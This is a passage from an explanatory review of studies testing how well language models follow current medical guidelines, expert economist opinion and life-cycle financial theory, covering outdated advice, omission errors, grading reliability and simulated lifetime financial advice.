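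The training cutoff explains few of these outdated answers. Vladika and colleagues put the cutoff of all eight models in 2023, and Cochrane had published the vast majority of the latest verdicts before then, so the training data could have included both the old and new versions.

Older advice may appear more often than revised advice in a language model's training data. Vladika and colleagues counted how many times the title of each review appears in Dolma, an open text collection that they identify as OLMo 2's training data. The count falls almost steadily with the year of publication, since older reviews have had longer to spread through websites, news reports and later studies. If models match the frequencies in their training data, this imbalance would favour the old advice.

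A simple calculation suggests how long such an imbalance could last. Suppose that the amount people write about a treatment grows at a steady rate $g$ per year, and that every writer switches to the new advice on the day experts revise it. After $t$ years, the new advice makes up

$$1-e^{-gt}$$

of all the text on the subject. It reaches half after $\ln 2/g$ years, which is about seven years if $g$ is 10% and three and a half if it is 20%. Many writers do not switch at once, so the real delay would probably be longer.

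The evidence for this is only correlational, and some of it suggests the opposite. OLMo 2, the only model whose training text Vladika and colleagues examined, gave the smallest share of outdated answers and did better on the new verdicts. The counts are also a rough measure. Updated Cochrane reviews often keep their titles, so counting titles does not reliably separate old versions from new ones, and writers may mention an old review to point out that it is out of date. The controlled training that Koopman and Zuccon propose for myths would also be a better test here.

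### Choosing between the old guideline and the new

A multiple-choice test from May 2026 better distinguishes superseded guidance from other mistakes. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected successive versions of guidelines by the same organisation and used a language model to turn their differences into 721 questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible options that match neither version, and "I don't know". The models had to answer without looking anything up.

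| Model | Current | Superseded | Two other wrong options combined | Don't know | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

All 14 models in the study chose the current recommendation at least about twice as often as the superseded one. When GPT-5 was wrong, it usually chose the superseded recommendation, which it picked about ten times as often as each of the other wrong options on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was less than four. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were recommendations that experts used to give. This may be partly because a recommendation that was once correct is a more convincing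 wrong answer than one invented for a test.

Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. The slow build-up of text about new advice could explain the decline before the cutoff, and Guan and colleagues suggest something similar. But it cannot explain why models still did fairly well on guidelines published afterwards. Their training data may have covered the trials behind those guidelines, or the newer option may have sounded more modern.

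The models were also poor at matching advice to dates. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier version of a guideline had recommended, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidance. In another test, they named each year from 2000 to 2026 in turn and asked whether the model agreed with the old and the new recommendation. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, although the reported percentages imply just 55 cases. Models often give the current advice even when the question is about the past, so they don't seem to be stuck at some earlier date.

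Search tools made only a modest difference. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of tools and fell to 76.6% with another. (The 79.7% figure is higher than the one in the table, apparently because it leaves out invalid and "don't know" answers.) Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the tools found the right guideline but also returned web pages that may have conflicted with it.

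### When the new guideline is in the prompt

A model may not apply a new guideline properly even when the prompt includes the relevant passages. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revised recommendations that they built from the guideline histories collected by Guan and colleagues. Each prompt contained the old recommendation, supporting passages from the new guideline, and an instruction to update the recommendation.

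Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 score the replies on two main measures. A reply shows *revision recognition* if it reflects the direction or meaning of the change. It achieves *full incorporation* if it includes every clinically important part of the new recommendation, such as whom it applies to, the dose or timing, and how strongly experts recommend it.

Guidance on peanut allergy shows how conventional advice can differ from current expert standards. The old recommendation was for high-risk children to avoid peanut until age three. The 2017 American guidelines say that babies with severe eczema, egg allergy or both should start eating peanut at four to six months, and that doctors should strongly consider an allergy test first.

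| Reply | Recognises the revision? | Fully incorporates it? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk children should avoid peanut until age three. | No | No |
| High-risk babies should now start peanut early. | Yes | No |
| Babies with severe eczema or egg allergy should start at four to six months. | Yes | No |
| Babies with severe eczema, egg allergy or both should start at four to six months, and doctors should strongly consider testing them first. | Yes | Yes |

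The third reply is clearly based on the new guideline and gives the right age, but it leaves out a condition, so a parent who followed it could feed peanut at home to a baby who is already allergic.

All 14 models recognised far more revisions than they fully incorporated. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
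| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Incomplete replies more often omitted part of the revised advice or stated it imprecisely than repeated the old advice. Qwen3-4B, which Zeng and colleagues studied in most detail, failed to fully incorporate the revision in 41.5% of its replies but kept superseded content in only 5.9%. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of replies with old content to 4.3%, but the share that fully incorporated the revision was almost unchanged at 59.3%.

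Old content remained in 10.7% of Qwen3-4B's replies when experts had changed only the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when they had added a new one. It may be easier to miss a change from "should" to "may" than a new instruction.

Part of the gap between the two measures comes from the task. The prompt asked for a concise recommendation, and replies were much less likely to fully incorporate the new recommendation when it was long. A reply can leave out a detail and still be good advice, as the clinical correctness column suggests, but many omissions mattered. Two surgeons reviewed 300 replies and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision. They judged 61 of these clinically incorrect.

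Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-5 to extract and verify the revisions, so a mistake at that stage could have affected the scores. However, the main result does not depend on using GPT-5 as the judge. The gap was almost the same when GPT-5.6 Sol rescored Qwen3-4B's replies, and the surgeons' scores showed a slightly wider gap on their sample than GPT-5's did.

### Training a model on the new advice

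Developers can also update the model itself. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, tried this with American cancer guidelines and Qwen3-4B. They looked for current recommendations that the model rejected, asked it what it would recommend instead, and turned the contrast between the two recommendations into training questions. They wrote the same updates in four formats to test whether the form of the questions mattered.

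The best format presented several similar patients with one shared list of possible answers, and the model had to match each patient to the right answer. After this training, its accuracy in assigning the current cancer stage rose from 57.6% to 64.8% on 1,992 cases. The other formats reached 61.5 to 62.7%. The updated model came close to GPT-5.4 (65.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (65.6%), which are far larger but had no special training for the task.

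Changing a model's knowledge can damage its other abilities. Huang and colleagues checked for this with HealthBench Professional, a test based on conversations with clinicians. Qwen3-4B's score rose slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263, after training with the best format. Two methods that edit specific facts inside the model lowered it to 0.099 and 0.087. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, but it also lowered the score, to 0.177 and 0.195, so the retrieved documents themselves seem to have made the answers worse.

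An outdated answer key can make an improved model look worse. On MedGUIDE, an older test of lung cancer treatment, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after the same training. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to MedGUIDE's answer key, which they say is largely out of date. On their own lung cancer cases, which use current standards, the score rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on MedGUIDE. This suggests that a strong model may still give many of the earlier recommendations, unless the key is less outdated than they think.

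### Agreement with current guidance

Most medical questions do not depend on a recent guideline revision. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026) tests models more broadly, with patient scenarios built from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors consult for current recommendations. The main test has 3,200 scenarios on diagnosis, investigations, treatment and complications, which the models answered in free text.

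The share of answers that followed the recommendations, or gave an acceptable alternative, ranged from 71.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fewer than 1% of answers contained a major deviation, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency. Treatment was the hardest category, mainly because models left out conditions, tests or safety checks.

A separate set of 630 scenarios covered recommendations that BMJ Best Practice had revised between December 2025 and September 2026. The seven Gemini models averaged 70.9% without web search or supplied guidance. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and placing the revised guidance in the prompt added 15.0. When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the superseded edition instead, every model did worse than with no document. The models followed the guidance they were given, so retrieving an old guideline can turn a correct answer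 into an outdated one.

The expert standard also depends on the country. On 731 pairs of scenarios where American and international recommendations differ, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the American versions. Some answers to the international versions used British expressions, such as "call 999", but applied thresholds more typical of the United States.

All the models did worse when the prompt contained the full text of the right guideline instead of only the relevant section. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2% on the main test with the section alone. A complete guideline covers many kinds of patient, so the model has to work out which parts apply.

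Google researchers tested Google's own models, and Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers. Physicians gave the same grade as the automatic grader on 89% of 200 answers, which is reassuring about the grading but does not show how other companies' models would perform.

Nine primary care physicians followed the recommendations in 50.5% of the same 200 scenarios, and in 70.0% after seeing advice from Gemini 3 Flash. The first figure probably understates their ability, because more than half of the scenarios came from hospital or specialist care. Doctors also tend to write short notes about next steps, while the grader looked for complete plans.

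### Potentially harmful advice

Agreement with a guideline does not measure how much harm the remaining errors could do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that harm in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The figures here come from the paper's expanded 2026 version, which adds ten variants of each case and focuses on 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval.

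For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits outweigh the harms. A model makes an *error of commission* if it recommends an action rated 3 or lower, and an *error of omission* if it leaves out one rated 7 or higher. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

Depending on the model, the advice contained at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. The rates vary too much for a single figure to describe the safety of AI medical advice.

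More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Models rarely recommended something dangerous, but they often failed to mention a test, treatment or warning that the patient needed. ChronoEvo found the same weakness using different methods, as did Bergamaschi and colleagues. Omissions are hard for a patient to notice because everything in an incomplete answer can be accurate.

However, the grading was strict. Wu and colleagues note that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Prompts that encouraged complete answers improved the general models' scores, so some of the missing advice was probably within their knowledge. "Potential for harm" also assumes that someone follows the advice exactly as written and does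 nothing else.

Every model also gave worse advice when Wu and colleagues changed details of a case that should have made no difference, such as an unrelated item of medical history. The clinical tools declined less than the general models.

In a randomised study, 101 physicians wrote plans for these cases with and without AI. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those using conventional resources, but scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added everything it suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their original plans or GPT-5.4's answers, so the physicians had also contributed something the model missed.

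All of these questions are written in a clinician's language, which should steer a model towards professional text, as the worked example of popular and professional documents suggested. Trials in which members of the public describe their own symptoms are a separate, harder test.

### Physician-written rubrics

In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), clinicians set the expert standard by writing criteria for a good reply to each health conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks whether a model's reply meets them. The criteria can include things a guideline would not, such as whether a reply is clear or asks for missing information.

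Models still have a lot of room to improve on the harder HealthBench Professional, where Huang and colleagues report scores of 0.538 for GPT-5.4, 0.509 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.503 for Claude Opus 4.6, out of a possible 1. A reply can lose points for leaving something out, so these scores don't measure the share of advice that is correct.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, question how well such rubrics measure accuracy. OpenAI had found that GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 5,105 examples in which two clinicians and GPT-4.1 had judged whether a reply was factually accurate, and found that the two clinicians disagreed on 1,258, about a quarter.

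With no independent answer to check against, the same data fit very different conclusions. GPT-4.1 could be right every time and the clinicians 78.5% of the time, or GPT-4.1 could be right 66.2% of the time and the clinicians about 88%. Kaul and Khurshid constructed these extreme cases to illustrate the problem, and neither is likely, but they show why agreement between judges does not measure accuracy.

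By Kaul and Khurshid's analysis, about 86% of the HealthBench Professional criteria about clinical facts or decisions rest directly on a passage in a guideline or similar document. The test therefore overlaps heavily with guideline-based tests, even though individual physicians wrote its criteria. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that clinicians asked to grade an abstract case may fall back on official documents instead of using their full experience.

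### Questions prone to misinformation

Models did far worse on a test that, unlike these, put much pressure on them to repeat popular errors. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025. Two experts rated each answer, and 49.6% were found problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

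BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that the researchers designed the questions to resemble common searches and misinformation, and to push the chatbots towards false or harmful advice. The result therefore does not show how often ordinary health questions get a bad answer. The questions are closer to the leading questions in the studies of psychology myths, where a false belief in the wording made errors more likely.

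The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, according to TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*. This may be because both topics have extensive official guidance, while popular writing makes up more of the text on nutrition and sport. That would fit the idea that the balance of training text affects accuracy, but Tiller and colleagues did not measure that balance.

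The experts found problems in 58% of Grok's answers, 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's, but each chatbot answered only 50 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The test is also almost two years old, and the later results from Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol come from very different questions, so we can't use them to judge whether newer models resist misinformation better.

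### Guidelines and patient outcomes

Nearly all of these studies treat agreement with experts as success. Kaul and Khurshid object that the purpose of medicine is to improve patients' health, and that guidelines are only a stand-in for that purpose. Committees revise guidelines slowly and must keep them simple enough to use. A model trained and tested on guidelines can learn to give advice that is easy to defend but not the best for a particular patient.

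In one published case, an 87-year-old patient with heart failure and swollen feet was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling, and furosemide, which treats swelling but had worsened a potassium deficiency. The physician recognised that the diltiazem was causing the swelling that the furosemide was treating, stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that bases its answers on medical literature and guidelines, recommended more furosemide. ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare also did not identify the link between the drugs.

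A single case can show how guideline-based advice may fail, but not how often. Kaul and Khurshid's survey of research is stronger evidence that testers rarely check for such failures. Of 789 evaluations of language models that nominally involved treatment, about 89% relied on guidelines or human opinion for the correct answer. Of the 4,609 clinical evaluations in the review they used, only 16 were reusable tests of treatment based on what happened to real patients.

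Better treatment plans do not always lead to measurably better health. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in primary care in which an AI system improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. The trial may have been too small or too short to detect a benefit, but it measured health outcomes, which agreement with a guideline is supposed to predict.

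Kaul and Khurshid propose training models on patients' treatment records and testing whether they can predict the results of randomised trials. They acknowledge the main objection, that any medical AI has to follow guidelines and professional consensus before people can use it in practice. They answer that medical evidence is full of uncertainty and that AI should help resolve it, not just pass on existing views.

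A good guideline already summarises trials, and it lets others check the advice. Patient records are harder to interpret because doctors give stronger treatments to sicker people, which can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Trials avoid this problem but report average effects, often in patients who differ from the person asking. Kaul and Khurshid recognise these limits and think researchers can partly correct for them.

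Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which doctors followed guidelines only about 55 to 60% of the time. Some of these departures come from error or outdated training, which a model could help to correct. But Kaul and Khurshid also cite a study suggesting that doctors follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, perhaps because they adapt the treatment more to the person. If so, a model that always follows the guideline would lose some good judgement as well as correcting some mistakes.

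Many questions have no outcome data yet. Before the LEAP trial, this was true of when to introduce peanut to infants. The most accurate reply then would have been that American paediatricians advised waiting but had little evidence for it. A test can reward such a reply only if it scores the strength of the evidence separately from the recommendation.

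## Economic judgement and personal finance advice

Economists rarely publish anything like a clinical guideline. The closest equivalents are panel votes on policy questions and formal models of how a household should save and invest. Researchers have compared language models with both.

### Matching the economists' votes

The University of Chicago's panel of economists, whose views often differ sharply from the public's, has sister panels for Europe and for finance. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses that 179 members of these panels gave to 885 questions between November 2011 and January 2026. They put the same questions to 15 models from five companies, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to answer as "an expert academic economist", choose one of five options from "Strongly Agree" to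 "Strongly Disagree", give a brief reason, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

An exact match means the model chose the economists' most common answer, and a near match means its answer was at most one step away from that one.

| Who answered | Exact match | Near match | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 6.7 |
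| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 7.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 8.4 |
| Individual economists | 52.4% | not reported | 5.8 |

The other nine models had exact-match rates between 55% and 61%. The economists themselves gave their panel's most common answer only 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better than that.

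Near matches are easier to get than the high percentages suggest, because "Agree" and "Uncertain" are each within one step of three of the five options. A useful comparison would be the score of a model that always answered "Agree". Such a model would probably match the most common answer at least 41% of the time, since 41% of individual answers were "Agree", excluding economists who had no opinion.

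The models chose "Strongly Agree" in 0.1% of their responses, compared with 13.1% for economists. A model that never chooses this option cannot exactly match the economists on any question where it is their most common answer, so some mismatches are differences of emphasis, not opinion. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to post-training that favours neutral answers. However, a general reluctance to take strong positions would not explain why the models chose "Strongly Disagree" almost as often as economists did (2.7% compared with 3.1%).

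The researchers also measured how closely each model's written reason resembled sample reasons for each of the five options, to look for conviction that the chosen option might hide. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, wrote the sample reasons. On this measure, "Strongly Agree" got 22.3% of the weight. But exact matches with the economists also fell sharply, to at most 38%, so the measure may be adding noise rather than revealing what the models would otherwise say.

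### Confidence

All 15 models were overconfident if we read a rating of 8 out of 10 as a prediction that the answer has an 80% chance of matching the panel. The gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to 38.9 for Grok 4.1, compared with 5.4 for the economists. On a stricter measure, which compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, 13 of the models did better than the economists.

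That comparison is a little unfair to the economists, because an economist can be 90% sure of an opinion without expecting most colleagues to share it. The models weren't asked to predict the vote either, so their ratings could also mean something other than a prediction.

A more informative test is whether a model becomes less confident when economists disagree. Of the five leading models that Gürdal and Torul compared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most, while Grok 4.1 hardly changed. On the most contested third of the questions, Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more likely to match the economists when their confidence was higher. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, confidence was almost no help in predicting a match.

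### Is the agreement an illusion?

Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' apparent expertise is often "an illusion sustained by training-data density". They mean that the models repeat a consensus common in their training text instead of reasoning about the economics, so they do badly where no such consensus exists.

Their main evidence is that the models did worse on questions that divided the economists. The date of a question mattered little in itself. The average error was higher on newer questions, but only by 0.007 points per year on the five-point scale, or about a tenth of a point over 15 years. When Gürdal and Torul accounted for how much the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain, this trend shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant.

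Some loss of accuracy on contested questions is to be expected, though, because the experts themselves disagree. Suppose that 45% of a panel agree with a statement, 40% disagree and 15% are uncertain. A panel member picked at random will give the most common answer only 45% of the time, however well that person reasons. To show that models are especially weak on contested questions, we would need evidence that their accuracy falls by more than that of individual economists on the same questions.

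Gürdal and Torul also did not directly measure training-data density, or how much text about each question the models had seen. They used disagreement among economists as a stand-in, but a model that reasoned well would also find contested questions harder.

A more direct test is to check whether a model's errors jump on questions that the panels published after its training cutoff, as they should if it relies on memorised answers. Only two of the older models had enough later questions for this test. At the cutoff, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.213 points (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no detectable change (−0.053, p = 0.664).

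Gürdal and Torul interpret this as a difference in how the two models generalise. But if we treat the two estimates as independent, the p-value for the difference between them is about 0.09, so the models may not differ. Even a real jump would not prove that a model had memorised answers, because the model lacks facts that the economists had on questions about policies announced after the cutoff.

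The models also seem unlikely to have simply memorised the votes. The panels publish their results, so many of the answers were probably online before the newer models finished training, yet the best model matched fewer than two-thirds of them. The models may still have absorbed the general consensus from textbooks, articles and news, as economics students do. The study shows that models often agree with economists, but it does not establish how they reach their answers.

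Gürdal and Torul also found that two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. They compared one answer per model, taken at a temperature of zero, with the personal opinions of many individuals. If a panel splits 60 to 40, two economists picked at random will agree 52% of the time. But two models that each give the majority answer a probability of 60% will always agree at a temperature of zero, because each always chooses its most probable answer. Still, the result suggests that someone who consults several chatbots will hear a narrower range of views than someone who consults several economists.

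The study has no answers from the public, so it cannot be used to score the models on discriminating questions. But its 885 questions probably include many that Sapienza and Zingales asked American households, such as the one about "Buy American" rules, so the model answers needed for such a score may already exist. The models were also told to answer as economists, so the results are a weak guide to what an ordinary user would hear.

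### What popular finance books recommend

Conventional advice on personal finance is easier to document than most because people buy it in books. In *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors*, Choi (2022) compared economic theory with the advice in 47 of the 50 most popular personal finance books on Goodreads. The other three did not cover the topics in the comparison.

The usual theory of saving, called life cycle theory, starts with spending. In its standard form, a household chooses how much to spend each year, $c_t$, to make the following sum as large as possible:

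$$\sum_t \beta^t\,\frac{c_t^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

The discount factor $\beta$ is the weight on next year's well-being relative to this year's, and is usually a little below 1. $\gamma$ sets how quickly the value of extra spending falls as a person spends more, and so how strongly the person dislikes risk. An extra $1,000 matters more in a lean year than in a rich one, so the household does best by keeping its spending fairly even. Saving is the income left over after spending, and should vary a lot with age.

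The books instead mostly recommend a saving rate that does not change with age. Twenty-one advise this, usually at 10 to 15% of income, and only one of these adjusts the rate for what the reader has already saved.

In a simplified, invented example, a worker earns $40,000 a year from age 25 to 44 and $80,000 from 45 to 64, then receives a pension of $20,000 a year until 84. There is no tax, interest or uncertainty, and the worker values every year equally.

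| Plan | Yearly spending, 25–44 | Yearly spending, 45–64 | Yearly spending, 65–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% of income, then spend the savings evenly | $34,000 | $68,000 | $38,000 |
| Even out spending, with borrowing | $46,667 | $46,667 | $46,667 |
| Even out spending, without borrowing | $40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Total spending is the same in each row. Under the 15% rule, the worker spends twice as much at 50 as at 30. Under the plan without borrowing, the worker saves nothing before 45 and 37.5% of income after that.

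Many popular authors respond that saving is a habit, and that someone who has saved nothing for 20 years will not suddenly start saving more than a third of their income. A fixed percentage is also easy to calculate. The theory describes the best plan for someone who will stick to it. Choi thinks that some popular advice rests on fallacies but may still be more useful to ordinary people than the theory, because it allows for limited willpower.

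Economists generally advise paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first. Ten of the books agree, but ten recommend another order, and nine of those endorse some version of the "snowball" method, which starts with the smallest debt. Suppose someone has $1,000 to put towards either a $1,000 debt at 5% or a $5,000 debt at 20%. Paying off the small debt saves $50 a year in interest, while paying down the large one saves $200. Supporters of the snowball method reply that clearing a debt motivates people to continue.

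The books and economic theory agree on other points. Twenty-four books recommend index funds, which track the whole market cheaply, and only seven recommend funds whose managers try to beat it. Many also advise holding fewer shares later in life, as most economic models do, though for different reasons. A language model that recommends index funds could therefore be following either the books or economic theory.

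### Simulating a lifetime of AI advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Taha Choukhmane, Tim de Silva and two colleagues simulated what would happen to people who followed a model's advice every year of their adult lives.

The researchers first asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI tool: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to divide their savings between shares and safer options. Of these, 952 gave usable responses. The messages were short, averaging 43 words for the description and 27 for each request. About half the respondents had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

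The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year had the following steps:

1. The program picked messages from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any personal figures in them with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer, with no memory of earlier years.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
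4. The program drew random changes in employment, income and investment returns, which determined the person's situation the next year.

In one case, the simulated person was 26, earned $68,810 before tax and had $24,380 in savings. The message came from someone who wanted to go out more without harming their savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, saving perhaps 15 to 25% of income, and a separate account for fun. It also suggested broad index funds for long-term savings. GPT-5 Mini translated this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, about 70% of which went into shares.

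On the main points of life cycle theory, the advice was much better than what respondents were doing. A third of them owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Over 99% of the simulated people owned shares, and almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Shares made up about 65% of their savings on average, and this proportion fell after age 45. Nearly all of it was in diversified funds. By 65, they typically had more than $1 million.

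Results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and, in the July 2026 version of the study, for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. The $1 million figure warrants some caution, because the simulated people follow the advice perfectly for 43 years and earn historical American stock returns, while the respondents' savings reflect how their plans actually turned out.

A model can improve on people's behaviour without improving on conventional advice. Popular finance books tell readers to save steadily, build an emergency fund and buy index funds, and many people do none of these things. A model that only repeated this advice would therefore also have moved the respondents closer to the theory.

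De Silva's explanation fits this possibility. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), an article from Stanford's business school, de Silva says that the models' bias towards saving may be unsurprising because much of their training text describes how most people save too little. GPT-5.2 also raised the subject of accessible cash without being asked. Terms such as "emergency fund" appeared in 84% of its answers but only 6% of respondents' messages. Of the 47 books in Choi's survey, 28 stress the need for an emergency fund.

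### Rules of thumb, withdrawals and drift

The advice most resembled the popular books where those books differ from the theory. About 31% of the saving rates GPT-5.2 recommended were multiples of 10%, as were 48% of Gemini 3 Flash's, although nothing in the theory favours round numbers.

For retirement withdrawals, the models mostly followed the "4% rule", which tells retirees to withdraw no more than about 4% of their savings a year. Seven of the 12 books that give a figure recommend 4%. Under the simulation's assumptions, savings split evenly between shares and safe assets earn an average of about 4% a year after tax, so someone who withdraws 4% barely reduces the original sum. In the life cycle model, retirees spend their savings down, and almost none withdraw as little as 4%.

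To summarise the advice, the researchers found the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that made a household in the life cycle model behave most like the simulated people. For GPT-5.2, $\gamma$ was 5.2, within the usual range, but $\beta$ was 1.044. At this value, well-being 20 years from now counts for 2.4 times as much as well-being today, which is a strange preference. A wish to leave money to heirs could explain it, but almost no respondents mentioned one. The researchers suggest that the models may be paternalistically recommending more saving than people would choose for themselves.

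However, many financial advisers recommend the 4% rule, so professional practice and academic theory give different expert standards on this point. The life cycle model also assumes that nobody lives past 90 and leaves out large medical bills, so retirees who worry about either have a reason to spend slowly. For the risk of living past 90, economists usually recommend an annuity, which pays an income for life, but only four of the books recommend buying one.

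The advice was also poor when people lost their jobs. When simulated people became unemployed, their income fell by about half and so did their spending, even though most had savings they could have used. In the life cycle model, spending hardly changes after a job loss.

The method may explain some of this. Only 53% of unemployed respondents included any number when describing their finances, and the program inserted a person's savings only where the original message mentioned them, so GPT-5.2 may often not have known that a person had savings. According to the March 2026 version of *AI Financial Advice*, GPT-5 Mini also had to treat advice without usable figures as a recommendation to save nothing and withdraw nothing. Spending then equals income, so vague advice to an unemployed person is counted as a recommendation to cut spending severely.

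The last problem is portfolio drift. If someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, a 25% gain in the shares raises their proportion of the portfolio from 60% to 65%. An investor who wants to stay at 60% has to sell some shares, which is called rebalancing. The researchers measured how much of this drift remained the next year. Almost none remained in the life cycle model, and an earlier study of real investors found that about half did. All of it remained among people following GPT-5.2's advice. Most answers were about where to put new savings and ignored existing ones, and GPT-5 Mini recorded a transfer only if the advice explicitly called for one.

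### What a professional-style prompt changes

The researchers then replaced the respondents' messages with their own long prompt. In it, they told GPT-5.2 to act as a financial adviser with academic training in household finance and life cycle planning, and gave it complete information about the simulated person.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, respondents' messages | Gemini 3 Flash, respondents' messages | GPT-5.2, professional-style prompt |
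|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor that fits the advice | 1.044 | 1.054 | 0.99 |
| Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | 30.7% | 48.3% | 14.6% |
| Retirement withdrawals of 4% or less | 98.1% | 94.5% | 8.8% |
| Portfolio drift remaining a year later | 101% | 98% | 100% |

(The text of the March version describes the first withdrawal figure as "over 85%", while the chart shows 98.1%. The contrast with 8.8% is large either way.)

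Most of the advice moved closer to the theory. People spent more of their savings in retirement and cut their spending less after losing a job. The discount factor fell to a normal value.

The researchers' prompt changed many things at once, so the result does not establish that GPT-5 Mini already had expert knowledge and needed only a professional prompt to use it. Professional wording does have that effect in the worked example of popular and professional documents. But besides the professional role, the researchers' prompt supplied every account balance, the expected return on safe savings and a retirement age. It also asked for step-by-step thinking and for exact amounts instead of a short piece of advice, so the model no longer had to interpret anything.

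The prompt also stated that the person had no dependents and did not care about wealth after death, which alone is a good reason to recommend larger withdrawals in retirement. Similarly, any adviser who knows that an unemployed client has $50,000 in the bank will give better advice than one who doesn't. The results show that GPT-5.2 can give advice closer to the theory, but not which part of the prompt made the difference.

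A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could add the missing facts to respondents' messages while keeping their wording, and separately ask for professional advice without adding facts. If the professional request improved the advice by itself, that would be evidence that the model has expert knowledge ordinary messages do not bring out. If the facts accounted for most of the improvement, a chatbot could achieve the same improvement by asking a few questions before it answered.

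Rebalancing did not improve, even though the prompt specifically asked whether to move money between accounts. GPT-5.2 also reported the transfers itself this time, so GPT-5 Mini's rule about recording them cannot explain the result. This is the study's strongest evidence of a weakness in the model's advice that better prompting may not fix.

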